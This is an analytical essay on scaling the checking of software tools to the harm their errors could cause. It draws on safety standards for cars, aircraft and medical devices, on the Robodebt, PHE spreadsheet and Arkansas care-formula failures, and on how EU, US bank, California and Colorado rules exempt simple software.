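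The pattern of failures can mislead if some makers report failures better than others, so the cause matters more. A typing error in one company's code is a reason to act against that company's product. The bias in pulse oximeters comes from a method they all share, so finding it in one brand is a reason to check every brand. The same applies when several products share a software library, or when the tests the whole class relies on could not have detected the fault. If nobody can find the cause, the agency has no good reason to assume that the other products are free of the fault.

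Sometimes the right response is to divide the class. AI devices with and without hardware might justify different rules if the difference in their recalls persists after adjusting for how often people use each kind.

All of this depends on people reporting failures that could lose them an exemption. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Thomas, 2013) proposes annual independent audits of how companies record failures. A company would also have to report every failure and change to an independent assessor. If the assessor found that the safety case no longer held, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or withdraw it. This would be expensive for a payroll spreadsheet but reasonable for software that can shut down a chemical plant.

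Lee and colleagues suggest that FDA could instead issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Manufacturers would then no longer benefit from keeping poor records. The condition should specify a number of monitored uses as well as a date. If doctors have used a device 300 times in two years without a failure, we can conclude only that it probably fails less than once in 100 uses.

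## Setting the level of checking by the harm an error could do

Whether one failure in 100 uses is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. That rate would cause little trouble in a program that orders printer paper but would be unacceptable in an insulin pump. Deciding how much to check a tool requires an estimate of that harm as well as an error rate. People may be tempted to skip the estimate for simple tools because they assume such tools can't do much damage.

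### Three simple tools that did wide harm

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme relied on a single division to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the "debt" came from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits.

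Suppose a student works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, then studies for the other half and receives a benefit. She correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she is on the benefit. Averaging her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden $13,000, and the government bills her although she owes nothing.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the way the government used averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's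 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The mistake was to assume that people on benefits earn the same amount all year. Testing the software against its specification would not have caught this, because the division was correct. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

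Officials could have found the problem by comparing the averages with people's payslips in a sample of past cases. Checking 500 cases, at two hours each and $100 an hour, would have cost $100,000, or less than 0.01% of the debts. While the scheme was running, tribunals also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it.

England lost Covid-19 cases in autumn 2020 through an even simpler fault, a file too long for Excel. Laboratories sent test results to Public Health England (PHE), the agency that counted cases, which loaded them into Excel. According to a Guardian report quoted in FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020), one laboratory's file was a plain list that could be any length. An Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, or 65,536 in older versions, and the program cut off any rows beyond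 that limit.

PHE left 15,841 positive results out of its daily figures between 25 September and 2 October, as its interim chief executive confirmed in a statement quoted by Behr. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reports that PHE also confirmed some files had exceeded the maximum size, though it is less clear which version of Excel was involved. The missing results delayed tracing of people the patients might have infected, according to Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020).

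Comparing the number of rows in each laboratory's file with the number that reached the database would have caught the error. A single test with an oversized file would also have revealed the limit. Digital Health reports that the health secretary told Parliament this was a "legacy system" that officials had decided in July to replace. But a plan to replace a tool doesn't protect the people who depend on it in the meantime. The spreadsheet's narrow task didn't protect them either, although the EU's AI Act makes an exception for some AI systems because their task is narrow.

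In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula that sorts people into "resource utilization groups" by their answers in an assessment and gives each group an allowance of hours. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

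Seven of them sued in January 2017. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to the case summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage's *Arkansas Department of Human Services* lists harms they described, including going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatments. A court temporarily barred the department from cutting the plaintiffs' hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order.

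In May 2018 the lower court barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The court based its decision on inadequate public notice, so no court ruled on whether the formula gave people the right number of hours. The nurses' figures may also have been wrong. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal agency that funds Medicaid refused to let the state go back to them, calling professional discretion "a subjective methodology".

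Even so, a 43% cut for someone who can't dress alone is a reason to look again. The department may already have had the data to try out the formula. *Court Ordered Information*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own chronology, states that the department began using the assessment in 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. So for about three years, it should have had assessment answers for people whose hours nurses still set. It could have run the formula on those answers, picked out the people who would lose the most, and sent a second nurse to see whether they could manage with fewer hours.

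These three cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often simple tools fail. Millions of spreadsheets and formulas presumably cause no harm. But the cases do show that a simple tool can be high-risk. In all three, an agency applied the tool to thousands of people before anyone compared its output with something independent.

### How car makers decide which tools to check

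With tiers, a rule-maker can ask for a quick check where an error would be a nuisance and a thorough study where it could kill someone. A rule with a single line that ignored harm would have to treat Robodebt's division the same way as a spreadsheet for splitting a lunch bill. Guidance for banks also scales the checking of a model to its materiality, or how much depends on it.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has one of the clearest systems of tiers. It covers the software that engineers use to write and test a car's own software, and calls the work of showing that such a tool is fit for its use "qualification". Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* sets out the categories, which engineers apply in order:

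1. They decide the tool's impact. If they can argue that an error in the tool could not put a fault into a safety-related part of the car, or hide one, the impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.
2. They decide how likely they are to prevent or detect the tool's errors. High confidence is TD1, medium confidence is TD2 and anything else is TD3.
3. They combine the two answers into a tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. A tool with impact TI1 is always TCL1. For a tool with impact TI2, the level has the same number as the detection rating, so TD3 gives TCL3.
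4. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the methods depend on the level and on how dangerous a failure in that part of the car would be.

A code generator can turn an engineer's diagram of a braking system into the code that runs in the car. An error in the generator could put a fault into the brakes, so its impact is TI2. If a company tests all the generated code on the car's own processor, against results that engineers worked out separately, the company can be highly confident of catching an error. The generator is then TCL1, and the company doesn't have to qualify it. For a company that installs the code untested, the same generator is TCL3 and needs qualification.

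Both companies could be using the same program. The lower tier applies only to the program together with the tests, so the first company loses it if someone later drops the tests to save time. For a program to count as "fully tested", the standard asks for a high degree of confidence, which leaves room for judgment. It can't require the company to try every input, since that is rarely possible.

Testing the output also makes the testing tools more important. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, describe a compiler, which turns written code into instructions for a processor. If it mistranslates the car's code, the tests will very likely show a wrong result. But engineers often use the same compiler to build the test program, and if it mistranslates that, faulty code might pass the tests. A second compiler from another supplier helps only if the two don't share the component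 that contains the mistake.

Slotosch and colleagues applied the 2011 edition of the standard to 37 tools that an automotive project used for 136 different tasks. They listed what could go wrong in each task and which existing checks would catch it. The tools' users then reviewed the list and rejected some of the supposed checks. After this review, 11 tools needed qualification. The team added more checks, most of them easy, such as having someone read a log of the compiler's settings. With these checks in place, only one tool needed qualification.

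The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Slotosch and colleagues compared it with using a ready-made list of default ratings. With the list, 25 of the 37 tools could be classified within an hour, but 12 of them would need qualification. Qualifying those 12 would take 120 days, assuming 10 days each. Analysing the 25 tools in detail and qualifying one would take 60 days.

Most of these researchers work for the company that makes the software they used for the analysis, and their sum leaves out the time people will spend on the extra checks in every later project. They also assume that the checks work. The radiologists trusted wrong suggestions, and someone who reads the same log every week without finding a mistake may likewise stop reading carefully. A company could test for this by occasionally putting a wrong setting in the log.

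### Tiers for aircraft, medical devices and factories

Aviation standards allow less credit for checks elsewhere in the process. According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets the qualification requirements. The FAA accepts both standards in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

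Once a tool needs qualification, its level depends on what it does and on the aircraft software it helps to produce. That software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the resulting tool levels, of which 1 is the strictest:

| What the tool does | Software A | Software B | Software C | Software D |
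|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks the software, and engineers skip other work because of the result | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks the software, and engineers skip nothing else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A code generator whose output isn't tested therefore needs qualification at level 1 if it writes the most critical software and at level 4 if it writes the least critical. If engineers verify everything it produces, as the standard requires for code written by hand, they don't have to qualify the generator.

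The second row covers a less obvious risk. Suppose a program searches code for calculations that could overflow. If engineers run it alongside all their usual tests, those tests may still catch an overflow it misses. If they drop some of those tests because the program found nothing, they have removed a safeguard. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, compares the usual series of checks to filters and explains that the stricter level makes up for removing one. A company that can't meet the stricter level may still use the program at level 5 if it restores the dropped tests.

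IEC 62304 divides medical device software into three classes by how badly it could hurt someone. Put simply, according to Johner Institute's *Safety class IEC 62304*, class A software can't injure anyone, class B can't injure anyone seriously, and class C could cause serious injury or death. Makers of class A software must document what it should do, test the whole system and control its release. For class B, they must also document the architecture and test in more detail, and class C adds documentation of the detailed design.

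When manufacturers choose a class, they have to assume that the software will fail. They can't argue for a lower class because a fault is unlikely, so nobody has to estimate an error rate before validation. Manufacturers can lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a motor that physically can't turn fast enough to hurt anyone. A person who checks the software's output can also count as such a safeguard, but the manufacturer has to show that this works, usually by testing it with users.

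Under FDA's current guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), medical device manufacturers sort the software used in their factories into two broad categories. A software function has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably makes the device unsafe. Manufacturers may check other functions less rigorously, and FDA accepts that they may want to divide each category further.

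The category depends on the function, so a single program can fall into both categories. A manufacturer may use a spreadsheet to record the temperature while a material hardens. FDA considers this use low risk, and assessing the supplier and installing the program properly may be enough. If the manufacturer adds a formula that uses those temperatures to judge whether the process is working, it may have to validate the formula.

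FDA's example of a restocking system, which orders materials and delivers them to the production line, resembles the two code generators. If a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them, a mix-up should not reach a patient, so the risk is not high. If the system also does the checking, the risk is high. FDA suggests testing high-risk functions with a written script and letting testers explore the others without one, but it allows either method for both.

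These rules cover different things, so a company can't simply choose the most convenient one. They also differ in how much credit they give for a check outside the tool:

| Rule | What it covers | What sets the tier | Can an outside check lower it? | Least that it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Tools for building car software | Possible effect on safety and chance of catching errors | Yes, anywhere in the process | No qualification |
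| DO-178C and DO-330 | Tools for building aircraft software | The tool's role and the severity of a failure in the aircraft | Only if someone verifies the tool's output | No qualification |
| IEC 62304 | Software in medical devices | Severity of possible injury | Yes, if it is outside the software | Requirements, system tests and release |
| FDA's guidance | Software used to make medical devices | Whether a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe | Yes | Supplier assessment and installation |

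The car standard gives companies the most reason to add checks, because a good check can spare them from qualifying a tool. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a company can skip qualification by citing a check that nobody performs properly. Slotosch and colleagues write that the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, instead classifies each tool in isolation, and that nothing else in the process can exempt a tool in its top category from qualification. That approach would be better where nobody can find out whether the checks happen.

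### Whether anyone can foresee the harm

All these systems depend on someone imagining what could go wrong. Someone setting up a spreadsheet for laboratory results would probably not have listed running out of rows during a pandemic on a risk form. If people can't foresee such failures, they will, in good faith, put dangerous tools in the lowest tier.

But they don't need to foresee the cause. Slotosch and colleagues started from general errors that a type of tool might make, such as losing data from a file, without knowing of any actual defect. PHE could have asked what would happen if some positive results went missing, and who would notice. Contact tracers would not have called the people whose results were missing, and no one was comparing the totals. Those two answers are enough to put the spreadsheet in a high tier, whether the rows vanish because of a size limit or because someone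 deletes them by mistake.

FDA similarly tells manufacturers to consider failures that are "reasonably foreseeable (as opposed to likely)". Its example is a power cut, which may be improbable on any given day but is easy to foresee over the life of a factory. Some standards also require more checking when the risk is unknown. ISO 26262 requires engineers to assume that a tool could affect safety if they can't tell whether it could, and IEC 62304 puts software in class C, which has the strictest requirements, if the manufacturer hasn't classified it.

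Lists of typical low-risk functions are less reliable than a definition of low risk. FDA's list includes software that processes, stores or organises data, which describes PHE's use of Excel well. FDA calls such functions "generally" low-risk, and its definition still depends on what a failure would do. A rule-maker who copied the list without the definition would treat a similar spreadsheet as low-risk.

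People can also foresee the kind of harm but misjudge its extent. IEC 62304 grades the worst injury that software could cause, and the aviation standard grades what a failure could do to the aircraft. Neither multiplies that by the number of people affected. This makes sense when a single failure can kill, but it would underrate a tool like Robodebt, whose debts averaged about $4,300 per person. An official looking at one of those debts might have called the harm moderate and the error easy to reverse.

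A tier system for tools that process many people's cases should also take into account how many errors could build up before anyone noticed. A billing tool might belong in a low tier if it produces ten wrong bills a year, recipients can easily disprove them, and the agency reads the complaints. It should be in a high tier if it produces thousands of wrong bills a week and recipients have to find payslips from years ago to disprove them. Starting with a few hundred cases and checking them before continuing would limit the damage if the agency misjudged how many errors could build up.

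### Owners who understate the harm

A tool's owner usually knows it best but also saves money if it is placed in a low tier. Robodebt began as a budget measure to recover money from welfare recipients. In the preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "a patently unreliable methodology" and found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in making sure the scheme was legal. The officials responsible seem unlikely to have chosen a strict validation tier for it.

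There is some evidence of gaming in medical software too. IEC 62304 gained a clause in 2015 to help manufacturers deal with products older than the standard. Christian Kaestner, one of the experts drafting the next edition, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that companies have to some extent used the clause "to cheat". The drafters plan to move it into a non-binding annex.

Yet Kaestner also says that another change in 2015 was meant to solve the opposite problem, manufacturers "consistently ending up in class C". A company may choose a higher tier than it needs because it prefers extra paperwork to an argument with an auditor, or because following one procedure for all its products is easier. A rule-maker should therefore find out whether owners have an incentive to understate or overstate the risk before adding safeguards against understatement.

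When owners have a reason to understate harm, it helps to make the highest tier the default and require a written argument for anything lower. The argument should rely only on checks already in use. Slotosch and colleagues followed that rule when they counted 11 tools needing qualification and lowered the number only for extra checks the project had accepted. Someone who doesn't benefit from lighter checking should read the argument, and the people affected should be able to challenge it. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit for recipients to get a hearing about a formula that had been setting their hours for a year.

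A written classification can put a named person's reasons on record at the start, when changing course is still easy. These safeguards would not stop a determined government, though. Tribunals were already telling Australian officials that averaging was wrong, and a risk form would have been easier to ignore.

### When tiers cost more than they save

Classifying tools takes time that people could spend checking them. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, warns that discussing the safety class sometimes takes longer than the work a lower class would save. It advises companies to develop all their software to roughly class C standards, because professional developers should be designing and testing their code in detail anyway.

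The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would reduce the three classes to two. Level I would essentially replace class A, and Level II would replace B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Merging B and C would end arguments about whether an injury counts as serious. But Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a German committee was discussing a document that could let manufacturers bring back something like B and C within Level II. The final draft is not due until 2028, so the three classes will apply for some time.

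If classifying a tool takes 2 days and qualifying one takes 10, as in the car project, a company that would otherwise qualify every tool saves time only if classification spares more than one in five from qualification. A maker of ventilators, where nearly any software failure could kill someone, may not reach that share and could reasonably follow the Johner Institute's advice. An office with hundreds of mostly harmless spreadsheets would reach it easily.

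A company can also save time by classifying tools in two steps. For the 25 tools in the car project, the default list took an hour and flagged 12. Analysing only those 12 would have taken about 24 days, and qualifying the one that still needed it would have brought the total to 34 days, compared with 60 for analysing all 25. This assumes that the list clears no tool it should have flagged and that engineers can study the flagged tools without studying the rest, which may not hold when tools check each other's work. An office could use an even shorter first step by asking whether anyone outside the room would be worse off if a spreadsheet were wrong.

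## Writing the exemption into regulation

An office manager can judge for herself whether an error in a spreadsheet would leave anyone outside the room worse off, but regulators have to write the exemption for strangers, some of whom would gain by interpreting it broadly. In 2025 and 2026, the European Commission, the US bank regulators, California and Colorado published texts that try to separate simple software from software that needs oversight. The texts base this distinction on different features, so a tool can be exempt under one and covered by another.

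The duties for systems that aren't exempt also differ. The EU's AI Act requires evidence of accuracy for high-risk uses, and the bank guidance deals with validation directly. California mainly asks for risk assessments and notices, and Colorado for disclosure, but all four had to define what counts as simple.

### Two ways to turn down a loan

Suppose a large bank has two tools for deciding on consumer loans. One is a credit score based on logistic regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to past cases, in this case loans that people did or did not repay. With two inputs, the formula might be

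*chance of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 2 × (debt ÷ yearly income).*

For an applicant who missed one payment last year and owes half a year's income, *z* is −1.2 and the chance of default is about 23%. Without the missed payment, the chance would be 12%. The bank rejects anyone above 20%.

The other tool is a spreadsheet with three eligibility rules that managers wrote from experience. Applicants must earn at least $30,000 a year, owe less than a year's income and have missed no payments in the past 12 months. The same applicant fails because of the missed payment.

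Anyone with a scientific calculator could work out either result, and either tool can reject someone who would have repaid. An engineer could type the credit score's formula into a cell of the spreadsheet. The main difference is that a computer estimated the 0.8 and the 2 from data, while the managers chose $30,000 themselves.

### The EU's test of inference

Most of the AI Act deals with "AI systems", although it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how to interpret this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle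 what the definition means.

The Commission distinguishes AI from other software by its ability to infer, which it judges mainly by how the system was built. A system counts as AI if its builders used machine learning, or if it reasons from facts and rules that human experts encoded. It does not have to keep learning after release, and a person may type in its inputs.

An explanatory passage in the Act, recital 12, says that the definition should leave out "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that run on rules written only by people. The Commission divides these into four groups:

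| Group | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Software that speeds up or approximates established methods | Learned shortcuts for simulating clouds in a weather forecast, sharing out satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | Software that follows fixed instructions or only describes data | Filtering a customer database, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
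| Classical heuristics | Rules of thumb that don't come from data | A chess program that scores positions with a preset formula |
| Simple prediction | Systems that a basic statistical rule could match | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's |

The Commission says that some of these systems do infer, but only "in a narrow manner". It adds that nobody can draw up a complete list of which systems are included or excluded, so companies have to judge each system by its own features. To do that, they need to know why the Commission excluded these examples. It gives three main reasons.

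### Rules that people wrote

Rules written by people are a plausible candidate for an exemption because other people can usually read them, but the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI even though their rules came from doctors. It also lists searching, sorting and matching among the operations that AI systems use to reason, yet it excludes a chess program that searches through moves and a database that sorts customers.

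The legal blog Data Protection Report analysed the draft guidelines and found no obvious logic behind the examples. It traces the problem to recital 12, which excludes rules defined only by people but includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The Commission seems to separate basic rules from complex ones, whoever wrote them, without saying when a rule becomes complex.

Whether people wrote a system's rules is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. People wrote Robodebt's income-averaging rule, which would probably count as basic data processing.

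### Performance that a basic rule could match

The Commission also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt some systems because they work badly. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers default, and the bank buys a neural network that predicts defaults no better than assuming a 10% chance for everyone. The network would fall outside the Act, even though it would accept some applicants and reject others for no good reason.

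A company would also have to measure a system's performance to find out whether it was exempt, which is work an exemption is supposed to save. The Commission's examples avoid both problems because nearly all of them just calculate an average. The Commission could have exempted systems that calculate an average instead of systems that perform like one.

### Many years of use

According to the Commission, people having used a system "in consolidated manner for many years" could be a sign that it does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calls this reasoning "bizarre" in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) and argues that length of use should be irrelevant.

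Long use can be good evidence if people would have noticed the errors. But the Commission's wording does not separate the age of a method from the age of a tool. Statisticians have used logistic regression for decades, but a bank may have fitted its credit score to a new group of borrowers last month. Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, so even after decades of credit scoring, most mistaken rejections go unnoticed.

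The Commission also does not need to cite long use to protect tools that companies already have. Data Protection Report explains that the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date unless somebody substantially modifies it or a public authority uses it. Long use therefore matters mostly for new products built with old methods.

### The dispute over logistic regression

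Whether the bank's credit score is an AI system depends on one awkward sentence, in which the Commission excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods".

Data Protection Report takes this to mean that regression itself could be excluded. It expects the financial industry to welcome the exclusion, because lenders and insurers commonly use regression to assess credit risk and price policies. Many systems that would otherwise be subject to the Act's high-risk duties would then be exempt.

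ICCL reads the sentence more narrowly, as covering regression only when someone is improving an optimisation process. It cites a later paragraph in which the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". Using logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance involves the second kind, so ICCL concludes that the Act still covers it.

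ICCL has the better argument. The European Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, including fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. A credit-scoring model learns in the same way from loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". But the Commission also says that "those models" can infer without going beyond basic data processing. That sounds more like a description of regression than of software that speeds it up, and a lender's lawyer could use it to argue for an exemption.

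ICCL also argues that this category should not exist. Recital 12 says that a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three should be enough to make a system AI. ICCL published its objections in February 2025, but the July version of the guidelines still contains the passages it criticised.

### Why leave basic software out at all

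Without an exclusion, every company would have to ask whether an AI law applied to its customer database. Data Protection Report suggests another reason for excluding long-established methods, which is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Both are fair reasons to exclude a word processor.

They are weaker reasons to exclude a tool that decides who gets a loan. The Commission points out that the Act will impose no duties on the vast majority of AI systems, because the duties depend on what a system is used for. A sales dashboard would therefore be subject to none even if it counted as AI. The exclusion matters most for simple tools used in ways the Act treats as risky, where an error could do the most harm.

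Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether the Act prohibits the use or might class it as high-risk, and to consider the definition of AI only if the use could bring duties. It suggests that the definition may not be worth arguing about for prohibited practices, since other laws probably apply. Rule-makers could write exemptions in the same order, so that nobody has to decide whether a sales dashboard counts as AI.

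Companies have more time to work this out than they expected, because EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

### US banks and the word "complex"

US bank regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2011 they issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should validate the models they use for decisions such as lending. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

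To count as a model, a tool must now be a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and deterministic rule-based software that uses no such theory. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old definition did not require complexity and also covered "mathematical" theories. The law firm suggests that banks review their lists of models, since some spreadsheets and simple rule-based systems may no longer qualify.

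The exclusion covers the arithmetic, not the spreadsheet program, so a bank could not exempt its credit score by calculating it in a spreadsheet. The score is probably still a model, because the agencies say that their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models", which include logistic regression. The bank could argue that a score with two inputs isn't complex, since the agencies do not define that word.

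Complexity appears again later in the guidance as a factor that raises a model's inherent risk, along with its assumptions and the quality of its data. Misjudging complexity does less damage there, because the bank will still check the model, though too lightly or too heavily. If a bank misjudges complexity when applying the definition, it may not check the model at all.

The managers chose the eligibility spreadsheet's $30,000 cutoff from experience, so the spreadsheet has no statistical theory behind it and is not a model. If analysts had instead studied past loans and found that defaults rise steeply below $30,000, the same spreadsheet might count as one. The exclusion for rules therefore exempts the version based on a guess, even though that version needs more checking.

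### How materiality works

Once a tool counts as a model, the amount of checking depends partly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Assessing purpose takes judgment, but the agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

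If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it can simply keep track of the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, a bank might treat its credit score as immaterial during a $2 million pilot and validate it fully before using it on $5 billion of loans. The validation would examine the score's design and compare its predictions with what borrowers did.

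Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. They also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and give losses, reporting errors and poor decisions as examples. If a bank relies on a credit score and wrongly rejects 1,000 people who would have repaid, it loses some interest, while the applicants may lose the chance to buy a car or pay for a course. The bank could follow the guidance closely and still give the harm to applicants little weight, although fair-lending laws might make it pay attention.

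The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, though they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. On the same day, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

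### Leaving generative AI out because it is new

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the US agencies exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The Commission, by contrast, treats long use as a sign that a system is simple enough to leave out.

The footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to any tool outside the guidance, so it does not let banks use these systems without controls. The bank still has to decide how to check both the eligibility spreadsheet and a chatbot, but without help from the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says bankers are left to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves.

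Regulators may have good reason to wait before prescribing a method for testing systems that change every few months. This is not evidence that the systems can do without validation, so an exemption should state whether validation is unnecessary or the method has yet to be chosen.

In April, the agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI. By June, examiners had begun raising the subject in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

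The most detailed follow-up is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published on 4 November. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The bank's eligibility rules might count as such an agent if they released loan money automatically.

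Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other relevant factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how it affects customers. It adds that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Even so, the OCC published two different approaches within seven months, one in April in which complexity helped decide whether a tool was covered, and one in November in which a simple tool could be among the riskiest.

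### Calculators and spreadsheets in California

California's privacy regulations include rules on automated decisions. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making entirely or substantially. Businesses must comply when they use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs, education or healthcare.

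An earlier draft of California's ADMT rules worried many businesses, and some commenters said it could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules exempt calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spellcheckers and various other tools, "provided that they do not replace human decision making", according to Red Clover Advisors' *Navigating New ADMT Requirements in the CCPA Regulations*.

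The condition removes much of the exemption the list seems to grant, so the list mostly reassures people who use spreadsheets in ordinary ways. The National Law Review mentions an example from a draft, in which a business used a spreadsheet analysis to decide whom to promote. The agency dropped the example from the final text, but a spreadsheet that makes such decisions alone would still be covered by the regulation.

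The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which wrote the rules, also removed the term "AI" from them. One commenter feared that companies could then claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that replaces human decisions, whether or not it uses AI. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that logistic regression is or isn't AI.

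A business can avoid the rules by having a person review the output, but according to the National Law Review, the reviewer must be able to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. According to Kegler Brown, a law firm, businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then assess the risks, notify people beforehand and offer them ways to opt out and get information.

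### Colorado's narrower list

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other information for decisions about individuals. Its duties apply if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits, among other areas.

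Colorado's new law dropped the old law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Companies must instead disclose their use of the technology to people, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Lenders that already send notices under federal credit law may be able to use the same notices to comply with both laws.

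The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

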